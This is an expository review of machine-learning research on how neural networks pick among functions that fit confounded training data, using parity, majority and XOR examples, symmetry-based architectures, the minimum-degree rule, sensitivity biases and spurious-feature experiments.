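The repair works because the shortcut was right on two of the three strings in each group, so the average is closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. It can fail if the outputs are not all 0s and 1s. If the correct answer is 1, outputs of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 average to 0.4, which rounds to 0 even though two of the three outputs round to 1. Lyle and colleagues construct a counterexample of this kind. Averaging also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-bit string with five 1s already has 252 rearrangements. Designers can instead average over a random sample of them, or use layers whose output doesn't depend on the order of the bits, such as layers that add up a value for each bit.

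Lyle and colleagues tested the second approach on ModelNet10, a set of household objects in ten classes, each object stored as a list of points in space. The order of the points doesn't affect the class. An ordinary fully connected network got 0.2 percent of the training examples and 65 percent of the test examples wrong. A network that ignored order got 24 percent of the training examples and 24.5 percent of the test examples wrong. The PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 0.533 for the network that ignored order and 1.75 for the ordinary one. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. A third network, which ignored only some reorderings, had a test error of 24.8 percent, so on this task partial symmetry worked nearly as well as full symmetry.

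### Starting weights that count

A designer can also leave the architecture unchanged and choose the weights from which training starts. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2019), in *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, did this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For n input bits, the layer has 4n + 2 units. Half start with weight +1 on every bit and compute ReLU(|x| − c), where |x| is the number of 1s in the input. The other half start with weight −1 on every bit and compute ReLU(c − |x|). In each half, c takes the values 0, 0.5, 1, ..., n. The output weights start at zero.

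At the start, then, the hidden layer contains the count and nothing else about the input, and the output weights can build any symmetric function from it. For example,

ReLU(|x| − 4) − 2·ReLU(|x| − 5) + ReLU(|x| − 6)

equals 1 when there are exactly five 1s and 0 for every other count. Adding such terms for the chosen counts gives the function. Nachum and Yehudayoff prove that gradient descent finds a good solution in a number of steps polynomial in n, whatever the distribution of the inputs. For a fixed level of error, the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n, although the number of weights grows with n². Their proof requires very small steps, which barely move the hidden layer, so that strings with the same count continue to get the same output.

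They then compared the counting start with random starting weights on 20-bit strings, using samples of 20, 400, 8,000 and 160,000 examples. On parity, a network with random starting weights could fit a small sample perfectly, but its error on new strings was close to one half, no better than guessing. With larger samples, it had difficulty fitting even the training labels. The results were similar for a randomly chosen symmetric function. With the counting start, training error and error on new strings both fell quickly.

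Setting the symmetry through the starting weights is less secure than using an order-blind architecture, because training can undo it. In an experiment with 30 bits, larger training steps reduced the training error faster, but the network stopped generalising, probably because the weights on different bits drifted apart.

An ordinary random start favours no particular bit, but the network can still learn a rule that isn't symmetric. Abbe and Boix-Adsera (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, state that if someone reorders the bits of every training input in the same way, a fully connected network with independent, identically distributed starting weights will learn the correspondingly reordered function just as readily. For example, it is as likely to learn to copy the second bit from suitably reordered data as to copy the first bit from the original data, and neither of these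 rules is symmetric.

Nachum and Yehudayoff could not explain why random starts fail on parity. The failure depends partly on how the starting weights are chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the parity of all its input bits if each hidden weight starts at randomly chosen +1 or −1. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, gradient descent with a little added noise and a particular loss function does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps.

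The difference comes from the sums the hidden units compute. When the bits are also +1 or −1, a unit's weighted sum is the number of positions where bit and weight agree minus the number where they disagree. Flipping any bit changes the number of disagreements by one, so for each unit, an even number of disagreements always corresponds to one input parity and an odd number to the other. Bell-curve weights make the parity harder to recover from the sum. In experiments with 50 bits, accuracy fell as Abbe and colleagues added more noise to the ±1 weights, and drawing the weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 prevented learning altogether. The success of ±1 weights is therefore specific to parity and similar functions, and gives no reason to think that random initial weights favour symmetric rules in general.

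### Training on rearranged copies

The designer can also build the symmetry into the data. If order is irrelevant, every rearrangement of a labelled string has the same label, so shuffling existing strings gives new examples that need no further labelling. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, tried this with a two-layer network of 512 hidden units. One target was the parity of 18 bits, with 7,000 training examples. The other, with 5,000, was the majority of three parities, each taken over one seven-bit block of a 21-bit string.

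The baseline was plain gradient descent, one example at a time. In the alternative, whenever the network already classified an example correctly, the researchers replaced it with a random rearrangement of that example before updating the weights. This is a rough way to search for arrangements the network still gets wrong. Montasser and colleagues call the experiment basic and plot test accuracies averaged over five runs without quoting final figures, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

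The amount of extra data is easier to estimate. There are 262,144 strings of 18 bits, and the 7,000 examples cover less than 3 percent of them. But the examples almost certainly include every count of 1s from 3 to 15, so rearranging them can produce nearly every string. Training ran for 1,000 passes, or 7 million updates. Even if only half of those used a rearranged copy, training would have included almost every string several times with its correct label. High accuracy on parity would therefore not show that the network had learned to count, because it could have memorised each string's label. The 21-bit task is a stricter test because its 200 passes allow only 1 million updates, which can't cover even half of the roughly 2.1 million strings.

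Lyle and colleagues show that a network can learn an invariance on its training data but lack it on other kinds of images. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, then measured how much the outputs changed when they rotated a new image. As training went on, the outputs changed less for digits but more for pictures of clothing. Averaging the outputs over the four rotations would have made the change exactly zero for any image.

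Large language models' answers to multiple-choice questions also depend on the order of the options, which should be irrelevant. In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang found that some orders improve the answers. They trained an additional network to pick a favourable order instead of removing the dependence.

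### When the symmetry doesn't help

The assumed symmetry may be false. For example, the majority of three block parities can be mistaken for a function of the number of 1s, but it also depends on which blocks they are in. If a string has three 1s, all in the first block, the block parities are odd, even and even, so the majority is even. Moving two of the 1s so that each block has one makes all three parities odd, and the majority becomes odd. Montasser and colleagues therefore used only rearrangements that leave the function unchanged, such as those within a block.

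If a designer allowed every rearrangement, many of the copies would get wrong labels, and a network that ignores order could not represent the target. The best it could do is roughly to output the opposite of the whole string's parity. On three quarters of all strings, two blocks have one parity and the third has the other, so the majority parity is the opposite of the overall parity. On the remaining quarter, all three blocks agree and the majority matches the overall parity. The network therefore could not exceed about 75 percent accuracy, however much data it had.

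Giving a network a true symmetry doesn't protect against a confounder that has the same symmetry. Parity and "either one or three 1s" agree on all of Baxter's strings, and both depend only on the number of 1s, so a network given only that number can learn either. Nachum and Yehudayoff's proof has the same limit. It shows that the network is right on strings whose number of 1s appeared in the training sample, but it doesn't cover strings with other counts.

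*Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models* (2020) shows this failure in an experiment with DeepSets, an architecture that computes a value for each bit, adds the values and passes the total to a second network, so order can't affect the result. After training on the parity of strings of up to ten bits, DeepSets failed to compute parity on strings of up to 100 bits. A recurrent network, which reads one bit at a time and updates a stored state, succeeded. Nothing in its design makes it ignore order, but it can compute parity by flipping its state at every 1, which works at any length. Ignoring order was not enough for this task, which also needed an assumption about how the rule continues to higher counts of 1s.

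Often the designer can't state the invariance. Montasser and colleagues consider a designer who has a list of candidate transformations but doesn't know which of them leave the labels unchanged. Minimising the worst error over the whole list can select a poor model. If every available model errs 49 percent of the time on one transformation, a model that errs 1 percent of the time on all the others gets the same score as one that errs 49 percent of the time on everything. Montasser and colleagues instead propose choosing the model that does well on as many transformations as possible.

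This approach still requires a list of transformations that includes the right one. An anonymous reviewer raised the same objection to another method, in comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020). That method was supposed to remove the need to know the invariance beforehand, but its designers had limited it to shifts, rotations, scalings and shears, then tested it on rotations. A rotation is easy to write down, but nobody can write down the function that turns an X-ray from one hospital into the image another hospital's equipment would have made of the same patient. Reweighting the training examples or retraining only the last layer doesn't require such a function, but both methods need some examples in which the confounder and the label disagree.

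## Boolean functions learned with some inputs withheld

Under complete confounding, several functions fit every training label, and a trained network computes one of them. Which one depends on the architecture and the training algorithm. For Boolean functions on a few bits, a researcher can identify the learned function exactly by writing it as a sum of products.

### Freezing one bit

A simple way to withhold inputs is to fix one bit. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) set one bit to +1 in every training example and let it vary in the test. If that bit is x2, the products x2x3 and x3 have the same value on every training input, so the labels are the same whichever product the target contains. They hypothesised that networks learn the product with fewer bits, here x3. If so, the learned function is the target with x2 replaced by 1, and it does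 not depend on x2.

The error from ignoring a bit depends on the bit's influence, which is the share of all inputs on which flipping that bit changes the target's output. A network that ignores x2 gives each withheld input the same output as the matching training input with x2 = +1, so it is wrong on exactly those withheld inputs where flipping x2 changes the target's output. Abbe and colleagues prove that half the mean squared error over all inputs, withheld or not, equals the influence of the frozen bit.

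In one example, the target is x2x3 when x1 is +1, and x3x4 when x1 is −1. With x2 frozen at +1 in training, the low-degree function outputs x3 when x1 is +1 and x3x4 when x1 is −1. It is wrong on half of the withheld inputs, and the influence of x2 is 1/2. A different learner might divide the weight equally between each product and the same product multiplied by x2. These terms would cancel on the withheld inputs, so the output would always be 0, midway between the labels. This learner would have half the squared error of the low-degree function but would get no labels right.

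The main test used 11 bits. Three of them encoded a position among the other eight, and the label was the majority vote of a window of up to three bits starting there. The researchers froze each of the eight bits in turn and averaged the results of 40 runs. For a fully connected network with four hidden layers and for a transformer, the error was close to the influence of the frozen bit. For MLP-Mixer, an architecture designed for images, the error rose and fell with the influence but was offset from it. When the sixth bit was frozen, x6 and the constant 1 were indistinguishable in training, and MLP-Mixer put as much weight on x6 as on the constant, even though the constant has lower degree.

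Even linear networks don't always learn the lower-degree solution. One target was 1 + 2x1 − 3x2 + 4x3 − … + 12x11. If x11 is frozen at +1, the training data determine only the sum of the constant and the coefficient of x11, which is 13. Ordinary linear regression with small starting weights gives each of them 6.5, for an error of 30.25. The low-degree solution gives all 13 to the constant, and its error is the influence of x11, which is 12² = 144, nearly five times as large. As the researchers added layers or reduced the starting weights, the networks moved from the first kind of solution towards the second, and their errors grew.

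### The minimum-degree rule

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) extended the hypothesis to other sets of withheld inputs. Many functions that fit the training data can have the same degree, so the paper uses a finer measure called the degree profile. It adds up the squared coefficients of all products with the same number of bits and lists the totals from the highest degree to the lowest. The majority of three bits, (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller number at the first place, reading from the left, where they differ.

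The minimum-degree rule predicts that a network will learn the function with the lowest degree profile among those that fit the training data. These functions can output any number, not only +1 and −1, and the sign of the output gives the predicted label. Exactly one function has the lowest profile, because if two did, their average would also fit the data and have an even lower profile.

For the three-bit majority with 011 and 100 withheld, the rule gives x1, the function that copies the first bit. It has the profile (0, 0, 1, 0) and gets both withheld inputs wrong. No other function of degree 1 or less fits the six training inputs, because two different functions of that kind can agree on at most four of the eight inputs.

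The outcome depends on which inputs are missing. In Abbe and colleagues' own majority example, the first two bits are never both −1 in training. The minimum-degree function is then

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3) / 2.

If the first two bits are −1 and the third is +1, this function equals +1, but the majority is −1. If all three bits are −1, the function equals −3, which has the correct sign. So it gets the sign right on one of the two withheld inputs.

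The researchers prove the rule for a random features model, a simplified network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values while training changes only the output weights. On d input bits, a typical hidden unit contains each product of k bits with an average squared coefficient proportional to 1/d^k, so building a high-degree product from such units takes large output weights. Gradient descent that starts with all output weights at zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights, which is the one with the lowest degree profile.

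The proof requires the target to depend on a fixed number of bits while the total number of bits and the number of hidden units grow without limit. It also depends on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum. If the activation squares the sum, single bits and products of two bits are equally strong, and the preference between them disappears. ReLU units give a weaker form of the preference. A second proof covers linear networks in which each input bit has its own chain of weights. It assumes small starting weights and applies only when one bit is frozen.

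The evidence for other architectures comes from experiments. The researchers trained four kinds of network on three targets with 15 input bits, using every input that was not withheld, and averaged the results over ten runs. The first target was a weighted sum of x0x1, x1x2 and x2x0. They withheld all inputs where x0x1x2 = −1, so in training each product equalled the third bit (for example, x0x1 = x2), and a weighted sum of single bits fitted the data perfectly. The second target was the XOR of two bits, x0x1, and they withheld the inputs where both bits are −1. The third was the sum of the products of every three neighbouring bits on a ring, and they withheld the inputs where the first three bits are all −1.

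In all three cases, the transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree function. The third case also tests whether the transformer learns the target's symmetry, because rotating the ring leaves the target unchanged but changes the minimum-degree function. The transformer learned the asymmetric function, so it did not infer the missing product from the regular pattern in the other 14.

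On the XOR target, the fully connected network and a two-layer network with mean-field scaling kept some weight on the product x0x1. Abbe and colleagues call this a leaky bias and found that large training steps can increase the leakage. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) say the evidence that transformers follow the rule is limited to experiments and proofs for much simpler architectures. Their theorem bounds a transformer's error using the target's degree and number of terms, assuming that training finds small weights that tolerate small changes. It doesn't determine what a transformer does on a withheld region.

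### One input withheld from parity

Parity allows an exact calculation. Let P(x) = x1x2...xn be the parity of n bits. Suppose the training set contains every input except one, p, and let g be a function that matches P on all the others. The coefficient of the full product x1x2...xn in g is the average of P(x)g(x) over all 2^n inputs. On each of the 2^n − 1 training inputs, P(x)g(x) is 1. If g has degree below n, the coefficient must be 0, and therefore

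(2^n − 1) + P(p)g(p) = 0.

Since P(p) is +1 or −1, this gives

g(p) = −(2^n − 1)P(p).

Only one such function exists, because its value is now fixed on every input. It gives the withheld input the wrong sign, whichever input that is. For XOR with (−1, −1) withheld, the function is x0 + x1 − 1, which equals −3 at that input instead of +1. For ten bits, the value at the withheld input is −1,023 times the correct label.

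A leaky preference for low degree usually gives the wrong sign too. If g keeps the full product with coefficient a, the same calculation gives

P(p)g(p) = 2^n·a − (2^n − 1).

This is positive only if a exceeds 1 − 1/2^n, which is 3/4 for two bits and 15/16 for four. A network that learned four-bit parity with 90 percent of the weight on the correct product would still get the withheld input wrong.

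The same reasoning applies when the training set omits all strings with more than r 1s. Write each bit b as 0 or 1, so that parity is the product of the factors (1 − 2b). Multiply out these factors and drop every product of more than r bits. The dropped products are zero on all training strings, so the shorter formula still fits, and Abbe and colleagues prove that it is the only fitting function of degree r or less. If r = 4, the value for a string with five 1s is

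1 − 10 + 40 − 80 + 80 = 31,

and for six 1s it is 129. Both are positive, which means "even". In fact the formula gives "even" for every string with more than four 1s. In general, it gives every string with more than r 1s the label of a string with exactly r. This is what the idealised counting nodes did when they labelled a string with five 1s as even.

Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 15-bit parity, the product of 15 inputs that are each 1 or −1, using only strings with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 −1s. With lower limits, the network put less weight on the full product and more on low-degree terms. They also used this preference for low-degree terms to speed up learning. A network trained first on strings with few −1s, then on strings with progressively more, learned 16-bit parity from fewer examples. But this curriculum ended with strings of every kind, so it doesn't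 solve the problem of withheld inputs.

### Thornton's parity experiments

Chris Thornton, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, had withheld single inputs from parity almost thirty years earlier. In *Parity: The Problem that Won't Go Away* (1995), he noted that researchers usually trained on all the inputs of a parity problem, which left none for testing generalisation. He trained networks on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings and tested them on the other one, chosen at random. The networks had one hidden layer of 3 to 80 units, and for each size he collected 20 runs that had fitted the training strings almost perfectly.

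The paper's summary describes the results as no better than chance, but the main text describes them as much worse. The second description matters more here because networks with no preference between the two possible labels would get the withheld string right about half the time. *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation* (Thornton, 1996) again reports an error considerably worse than chance. Thornton also tested C4.5, an algorithm that learns a decision tree by splitting on one input bit at a time, and it was wrong in all 16 cases.

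Thornton's explanation is that removing one string creates a misleading correlation. Suppose the withheld string is 0000, whose label is 0. Of the remaining 15 strings, eight have the label 1 and seven have the label 0. Among the seven that start with 0, four have the label 1. Among the three that start with 00, two do. The only remaining string that starts with 000 is 0001, and its label is 1. So whichever bits are compared, most of the remaining strings that match 0000 on those bits have the wrong label. A decision tree that splits the data until all the training strings at each endpoint have the same label will therefore group 0000 with a string that differs from it in one bit, and all four such strings have the label 1.

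The minimum-degree calculation gives the same wrong sign for all 16 strings, so it agrees with Thornton's results. But he didn't measure the coefficients of the learned functions, and his results can't distinguish the minimum-degree rule from other preferences that favour the same label.

The way the inputs are encoded can also matter. Thornton constructed a 16-case problem whose underlying rule is parity. One attribute has four values (heat, electricity, moisture and silicon), but heat and moisture always have the same effect on the label, as do electricity and silicon. Networks did badly on a withheld case at first, but reliably got it right when Thornton gave each value its own yes-or-no input, even with only two hidden units. The same recoding did not help with four-bit parity.

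Some researchers objected that the task was unfair. Damper (1997), in *Parity is not a generalisation problem*, argues that a learner without prior information will discover regularities of this kind only by luck. The objection is right that the training labels don't determine the label of the missing string. But it doesn't account for networks that do worse than chance, because these systematically prefer the wrong answer.

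### A transformer that recovered a missing XOR entry

Gray (2026) reported the opposite outcome in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, after training two-layer transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell was 0 or 1, and its next value was the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred, so the network never received the correct output for it.

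The network got indirect evidence about the missing entry because it had to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions from each step as input for the next. If it predicted the wrong value for a cell after the hidden pattern, that mistake changed its predictions for the cell and its two neighbours one step later. Training did correct errors in most of those cells. Gray passed the predicted probabilities from step to step without rounding them, so gradients could carry the correction back to the original mistake.

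The network recovered the missing entry within 50 passes through the training data in only 8 of 80 runs. For the patterns that had failed, training for 220 passes succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. Gray fitted polynomials to the functions learned by two networks that always got the hidden pattern right, and found the interaction terms that XOR requires. On a different rule with 32 entries, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, probably because the other 24 entries gave more evidence. When the network predicted only one step of that rule, no run succeeded, and accuracy on the hidden entries was about the same as from always guessing their most common output.

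Gray also proves that methods that predict from similar examples, such as nearest neighbours and many kernel methods, must get the missing XOR entry wrong because, as Thornton noted, every pattern one bit away has the opposite label. The transformer's accuracy on the hidden pattern also stayed near 0 percent, rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing, until its accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85 percent. Accuracy on the hidden pattern then rose sharply.

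The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but not the minimum-degree rule, because the confounding was incomplete. Gray checked what information the data contained with an equation solver and found that one step left the hidden outputs undetermined, but two steps determined them fully. A network with the wrong entry therefore had a higher training loss than one with the right entry, whereas in Thornton's experiments both kinds of network had a loss of zero.

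Gray found a similar effect in a second task, in which an ordinary transformer had to work out which two operations, such as XOR or a bit shift, connected a set of numbers. The training data contained 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. Both operations in the missing pair appeared in other pairs, so here too the data contained indirect evidence. The transformer often solved problems with the missing pair, but its accuracy fell by roughly half when its training examples left out the intermediate steps.

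### Other measures of simplicity

Degree is only one measure of a function's simplicity. Sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given input, and average sensitivity is its mean over all inputs. The entropy of a Boolean function measures how evenly its outputs are split between 0 and 1, and ranges from 0 bits for a constant function to 1 bit for an even split. Another measure is the length of the shortest logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins ANDs with ORs. For example, the shortest DNF formula for the majority of three bits is "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3)", which mentions bits six times.

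The table applies these measures to the four functions that fit the six training labels in the three-bit example.

| Function | Weight on x1x2x3 | Average sensitivity | Entropy (bits) | Bits mentioned in shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and (x2 or x3) | 1/16 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 4 |
| x1 or (x2 and x3) | 1/16 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Majority | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 |

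Copying the first bit is the simplest function by degree, sensitivity and formula length. By entropy, the simplest are the two functions that get only one withheld input right. Majority, the intended rule, is not the simplest by any of the four measures.

In four-bit parity with one input withheld, giving that input the wrong label lowers the function's average sensitivity from 4 to 3.5. It also lowers the entropy, because the split between 0s and 1s becomes uneven, and reduces the number of bits mentioned in the shortest DNF from 32 to 28. All three measures therefore favour the wrong label, and Thornton's results are consistent with any of them.

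The evidence for entropy's role comes from untrained networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) examines how often random weights produce each Boolean function. It proves that, for very wide networks, the preference for low entropy grows with the number of ReLU layers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Bayes' rule to relate these frequencies to training. Functions that contradict a training label are ruled out, and the rest keep their original relative probabilities. Gradient descent may only approximate this process, but if training works roughly this way, which of the four functions in the table a network learns depends on how often random weights produce each one.

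Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks with discrete weights in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. Each network corresponds to exactly one DNF formula, so formula length is a natural measure for these networks, and a researcher can read the learned rule directly from the weights. They trained the networks with a random search method instead of gradient descent, which limits what the results imply for ordinary networks.

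### Sensitivity in transformers

Much recent work on transformers uses sensitivity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that average sensitivity hides an important difference between functions. They look at how many strings have a sensitivity of zero, meaning that flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes the output, and "copy the first bit" has none because flipping the first bit always does. Majority has a great many, because a single flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

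One proof shows that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings. This rules out parity and copying the first bit, but not majority. In the accompanying experiments, the skew towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers reliably learned majority.

This reverses the ranking in the table, where copying the first bit looks simpler than majority. The theorem doesn't contradict the prediction for three bits, because it concerns a transformer of fixed size that must handle inputs of every length with a minimum level of confidence. But it does show that a transformer may be unable to apply a rule to long inputs even if the rule looks like an obvious shortcut on short ones.

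A preference for low sensitivity can lead a network to learn a wrong rule even when no inputs are missing. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then randomly flipped some of its bits before showing it to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the rule for clean strings.

A network trained on noisy inputs might not learn the intended rule. Suppose the rule is "x1 and x2" and each bit has a 30 percent chance of being flipped. When the network receives 11, the chance that the original was also 11 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The label is therefore slightly more likely to be 0, so 0 is the best prediction even for this string. A network that always outputs 0 has the lowest possible error on noisy data, in training and in testing, but it is wrong on the clean string 11.

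Peters and colleagues proved that for random Boolean functions on many bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the target. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random sparse functions, which each depend on only a few bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed to learn the target. The exceptions were functions for which the target is also the best rule for noisy inputs, such as parity and the majority of an odd number of bits. Transformers learned sparse versions of these two functions more reliably than LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Success on parity and majority, which are standard test functions, is therefore weak evidence of success on other functions.

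To isolate the effect of simplicity, the researchers chose a target that was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much simpler, less sensitive rule. Transformers learned the simpler rule. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the term's strength was within a narrow range. Adding the term generally failed when the simpler rule was much more accurate than the target on noisy data.

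### How a learned parity rule changes as data accumulate

The experiments so far compare functions at the end of training. In *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, Ma (2026) trained a transformer to read 11-bit strings and output the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on up to all 11. To follow the whole function during training, Ma recorded the transformer's answers for all 2,048 possible strings at many points.

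For each output, Ma arranged the answers in a table, with a row for every setting of the first five bits and a column for every setting of the last six. For parity, every row is either one pattern or its exact opposite, so a single pattern describes the whole table. Ma's measure, the effective rank, is 1 for such a table and rises when it takes more independent patterns to describe the rows.

Rank is another measure of simplicity, and minimizing it gives a different label for a withheld parity input than minimizing degree does. If a table of +1s and −1s has rank 1, any three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, because the product of all four must be +1. When the three remaining entries of XOR's table are +1, −1 and −1, the missing entry must therefore be +1, which is correct. The minimum-degree function gives −3. A designer who knew that the table had rank 1 could fill in the missing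 label, just as a designer who knew that majority was symmetric could in the three-bit example.

The transformers did not follow this measure consistently. Ma took networks trained on 64 examples, added between 16 and 1,216 new ones, and continued training. As a control, Ma gave copies of the same networks an equal number of repeated examples. Small additions of new examples raised the effective rank, so the functions became more complicated, while large additions lowered it and brought the functions closer to parity. New data therefore did not always bring the learned function closer to the target, even though it always reduces the number of functions that fit.

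A network that has learned the target function may later move away from it. Ma trained 30 networks on 1,280 random draws, which covered 963 different strings. Twenty-four of the networks learned parity and then moved away from it, although the training data had not changed. Twenty of those later returned close to parity, but their recovered functions did not exactly match the earlier ones. So the function a researcher finds can depend on when training stops, as well as on the data and the architecture.

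### Changing the preference

If the preference for simple functions causes the error, a designer can try to change that preference. Teney, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function. Earlier work had traced much of the preference to ReLUs, so they used training to find a replacement. They represented the activation as a line with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve the network's performance on held-back data. Each round started from new random weights so the activation would not be tailored to one network.

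The researchers measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. For classifying small images, the learned activations were barely better than ReLUs. When the procedure started from a ReLU, it produced a smooth version that closely resembled a widely used activation. But when the same networks had to output the class as a number, learned activations clearly improved accuracy, and the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activations closed the performance gap between neural networks and decision trees.

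Teney and colleagues also found that, in cases of shortcut learning, different activation functions could steer a network towards different features of the same images. Learned activation functions could also eliminate grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising that networks normally show on some algorithmic tasks. A designer can therefore adjust the preference for simplicity, and the best setting depends on the task.

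Under complete confounding, however, held-back data from the same source cannot help the outer loop favour the intended rule. Teney and colleagues' method can use held-back data from a different distribution, but those data must include 011 or 100 with its correct label for the method to favour majority over copying the first bit.

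## A misleading bit placed beside an XOR or parity rule

When confounding is only partial, relying on the shortcut no longer gives the lowest possible training loss. A network may still learn the shortcut first and keep it for a long time. How long depends partly on how simple the shortcut is and how rarely it fails, and a researcher using Boolean data can set both exactly.

### A data set with an adjustable shortcut

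In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) divided each input into three blocks of bits. The label is a Boolean function of the core block. A simpler function of the spurious block agrees with the label on a share of examples that the researchers choose, and the third block is random.

The core and spurious features were parity or staircase functions. In a typical parity experiment, the label was the parity of ten bits, and the shortcut was the parity of four others, which agreed with the label on 90 percent of examples. A staircase function adds up x1, x1x2, x1x2x3 and so on, and outputs the sign of the total. It is much easier to learn than a parity of the same degree, because a network that has learned x1 can build on it to find x1x2, and then x1x2x3.

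Most networks had one hidden layer of 100 units. Every batch contained new examples, so the networks couldn't memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. The researchers measured how closely a network's predictions followed each feature on balanced data, where the two features agree half the time, to find out which feature it relied on. They also froze the hidden layer and trained a new output layer to compute each feature, to find out what the network had learned but might not be using.

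The network learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. A shortcut almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning. Correlation strength made little difference until the shortcut and the core feature agreed on about 80 percent of examples, after which training time rose sharply. Even at 99 percent agreement, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

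That success depended on an endless supply of new examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many of the networks trained on parity ended up relying little on the core feature, and the outcome varied greatly with the random starting weights. With a fixed set, a network can memorise the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did.

The hidden units usually split into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious bits and the other with large weights on the core bits. The core group consisted of units that had not learned the shortcut early in training. A similar split appeared with images that joined a photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1. When the researchers retrained the output layer for each task separately, 86 units had substantial weights for the vehicle and 81 for the digit, but only five had them for both.

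Learning the core feature did not necessarily remove the shortcut. At about 60 percent agreement, the shortcut faded as the core feature emerged, but at high agreement it stayed in both layers. With parities, the network followed the shortcut first and learned the core rule later, whereas with staircases it learned parts of both at the same time. Some correction methods stop training early and treat the examples the network misclassifies as minority examples, which works only if the network clearly learns the shortcut first.

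### How the shortcut slows the core feature

Let λ be the share of examples on which the shortcut disagrees with the label. (Qiu and colleagues use λ for the share on which it agrees.) With parities, the shortcut has an advantage from the first step. Suppose a hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on every bit. It activates when most of the bits are +1, so it computes a majority function. The gradient on its weights depends on the coefficients of the majority function when it is written as a sum of products of bits, and those coefficients shrink quickly as the products get longer.

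Write M_k for the coefficient of a product of k bits in the majority of all the bits. Compared with the gradient on an irrelevant bit, the extra gradient has size

- ½ |M_(c−1) − M_(c+1)| on a bit of a c-bit core parity,
- (½ − λ) |M_(s−1) − M_(s+1)| on a bit of an s-bit spurious parity.

For inputs of 21 bits with c = 10, s = 4 and λ = 0.1, these are about 0.00027 and 0.0044. The spurious bits therefore start with an advantage about 16 times as large, even though the shortcut is wrong on a tenth of the examples.

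Once the network has learned the shortcut, training examples have less influence on the gradient on average. Under cross-entropy (logistic) loss, the usual loss for classification, an example's influence is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label. If λ = 0.1 and the network uses only the shortcut, the best it can do is give 90 percent probability to the label that the shortcut suggests. The majority examples, 90 percent of the data, then have an influence of 0.1 each, and the minority examples, the other 10 percent, have an influence of 0.9 each. Each group contributes 0.09 to the average, which is therefore 0.18. Without a shortcut, the network would start by giving every label a probability of one half, and the average would be 0.5.

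The gradient for the core feature is therefore 0.18/0.5, or 36 percent, of what it would have been. Qiu and colleagues prove that the general ratio is 4λ(1 − λ) when the network's remaining units still have outputs near zero.

| Shortcut agrees with label | λ | Gradient left for the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4% |

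The table helps explain why the correlation seemed harmless up to about 80 percent agreement. The remaining gradient falls slowly at first and then steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest another cause, that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above some level of agreement. But in the 21-bit example that level is about 52 percent, so their explanation can't account for a threshold near 80 percent when the shortcut is so much simpler than the core rule.

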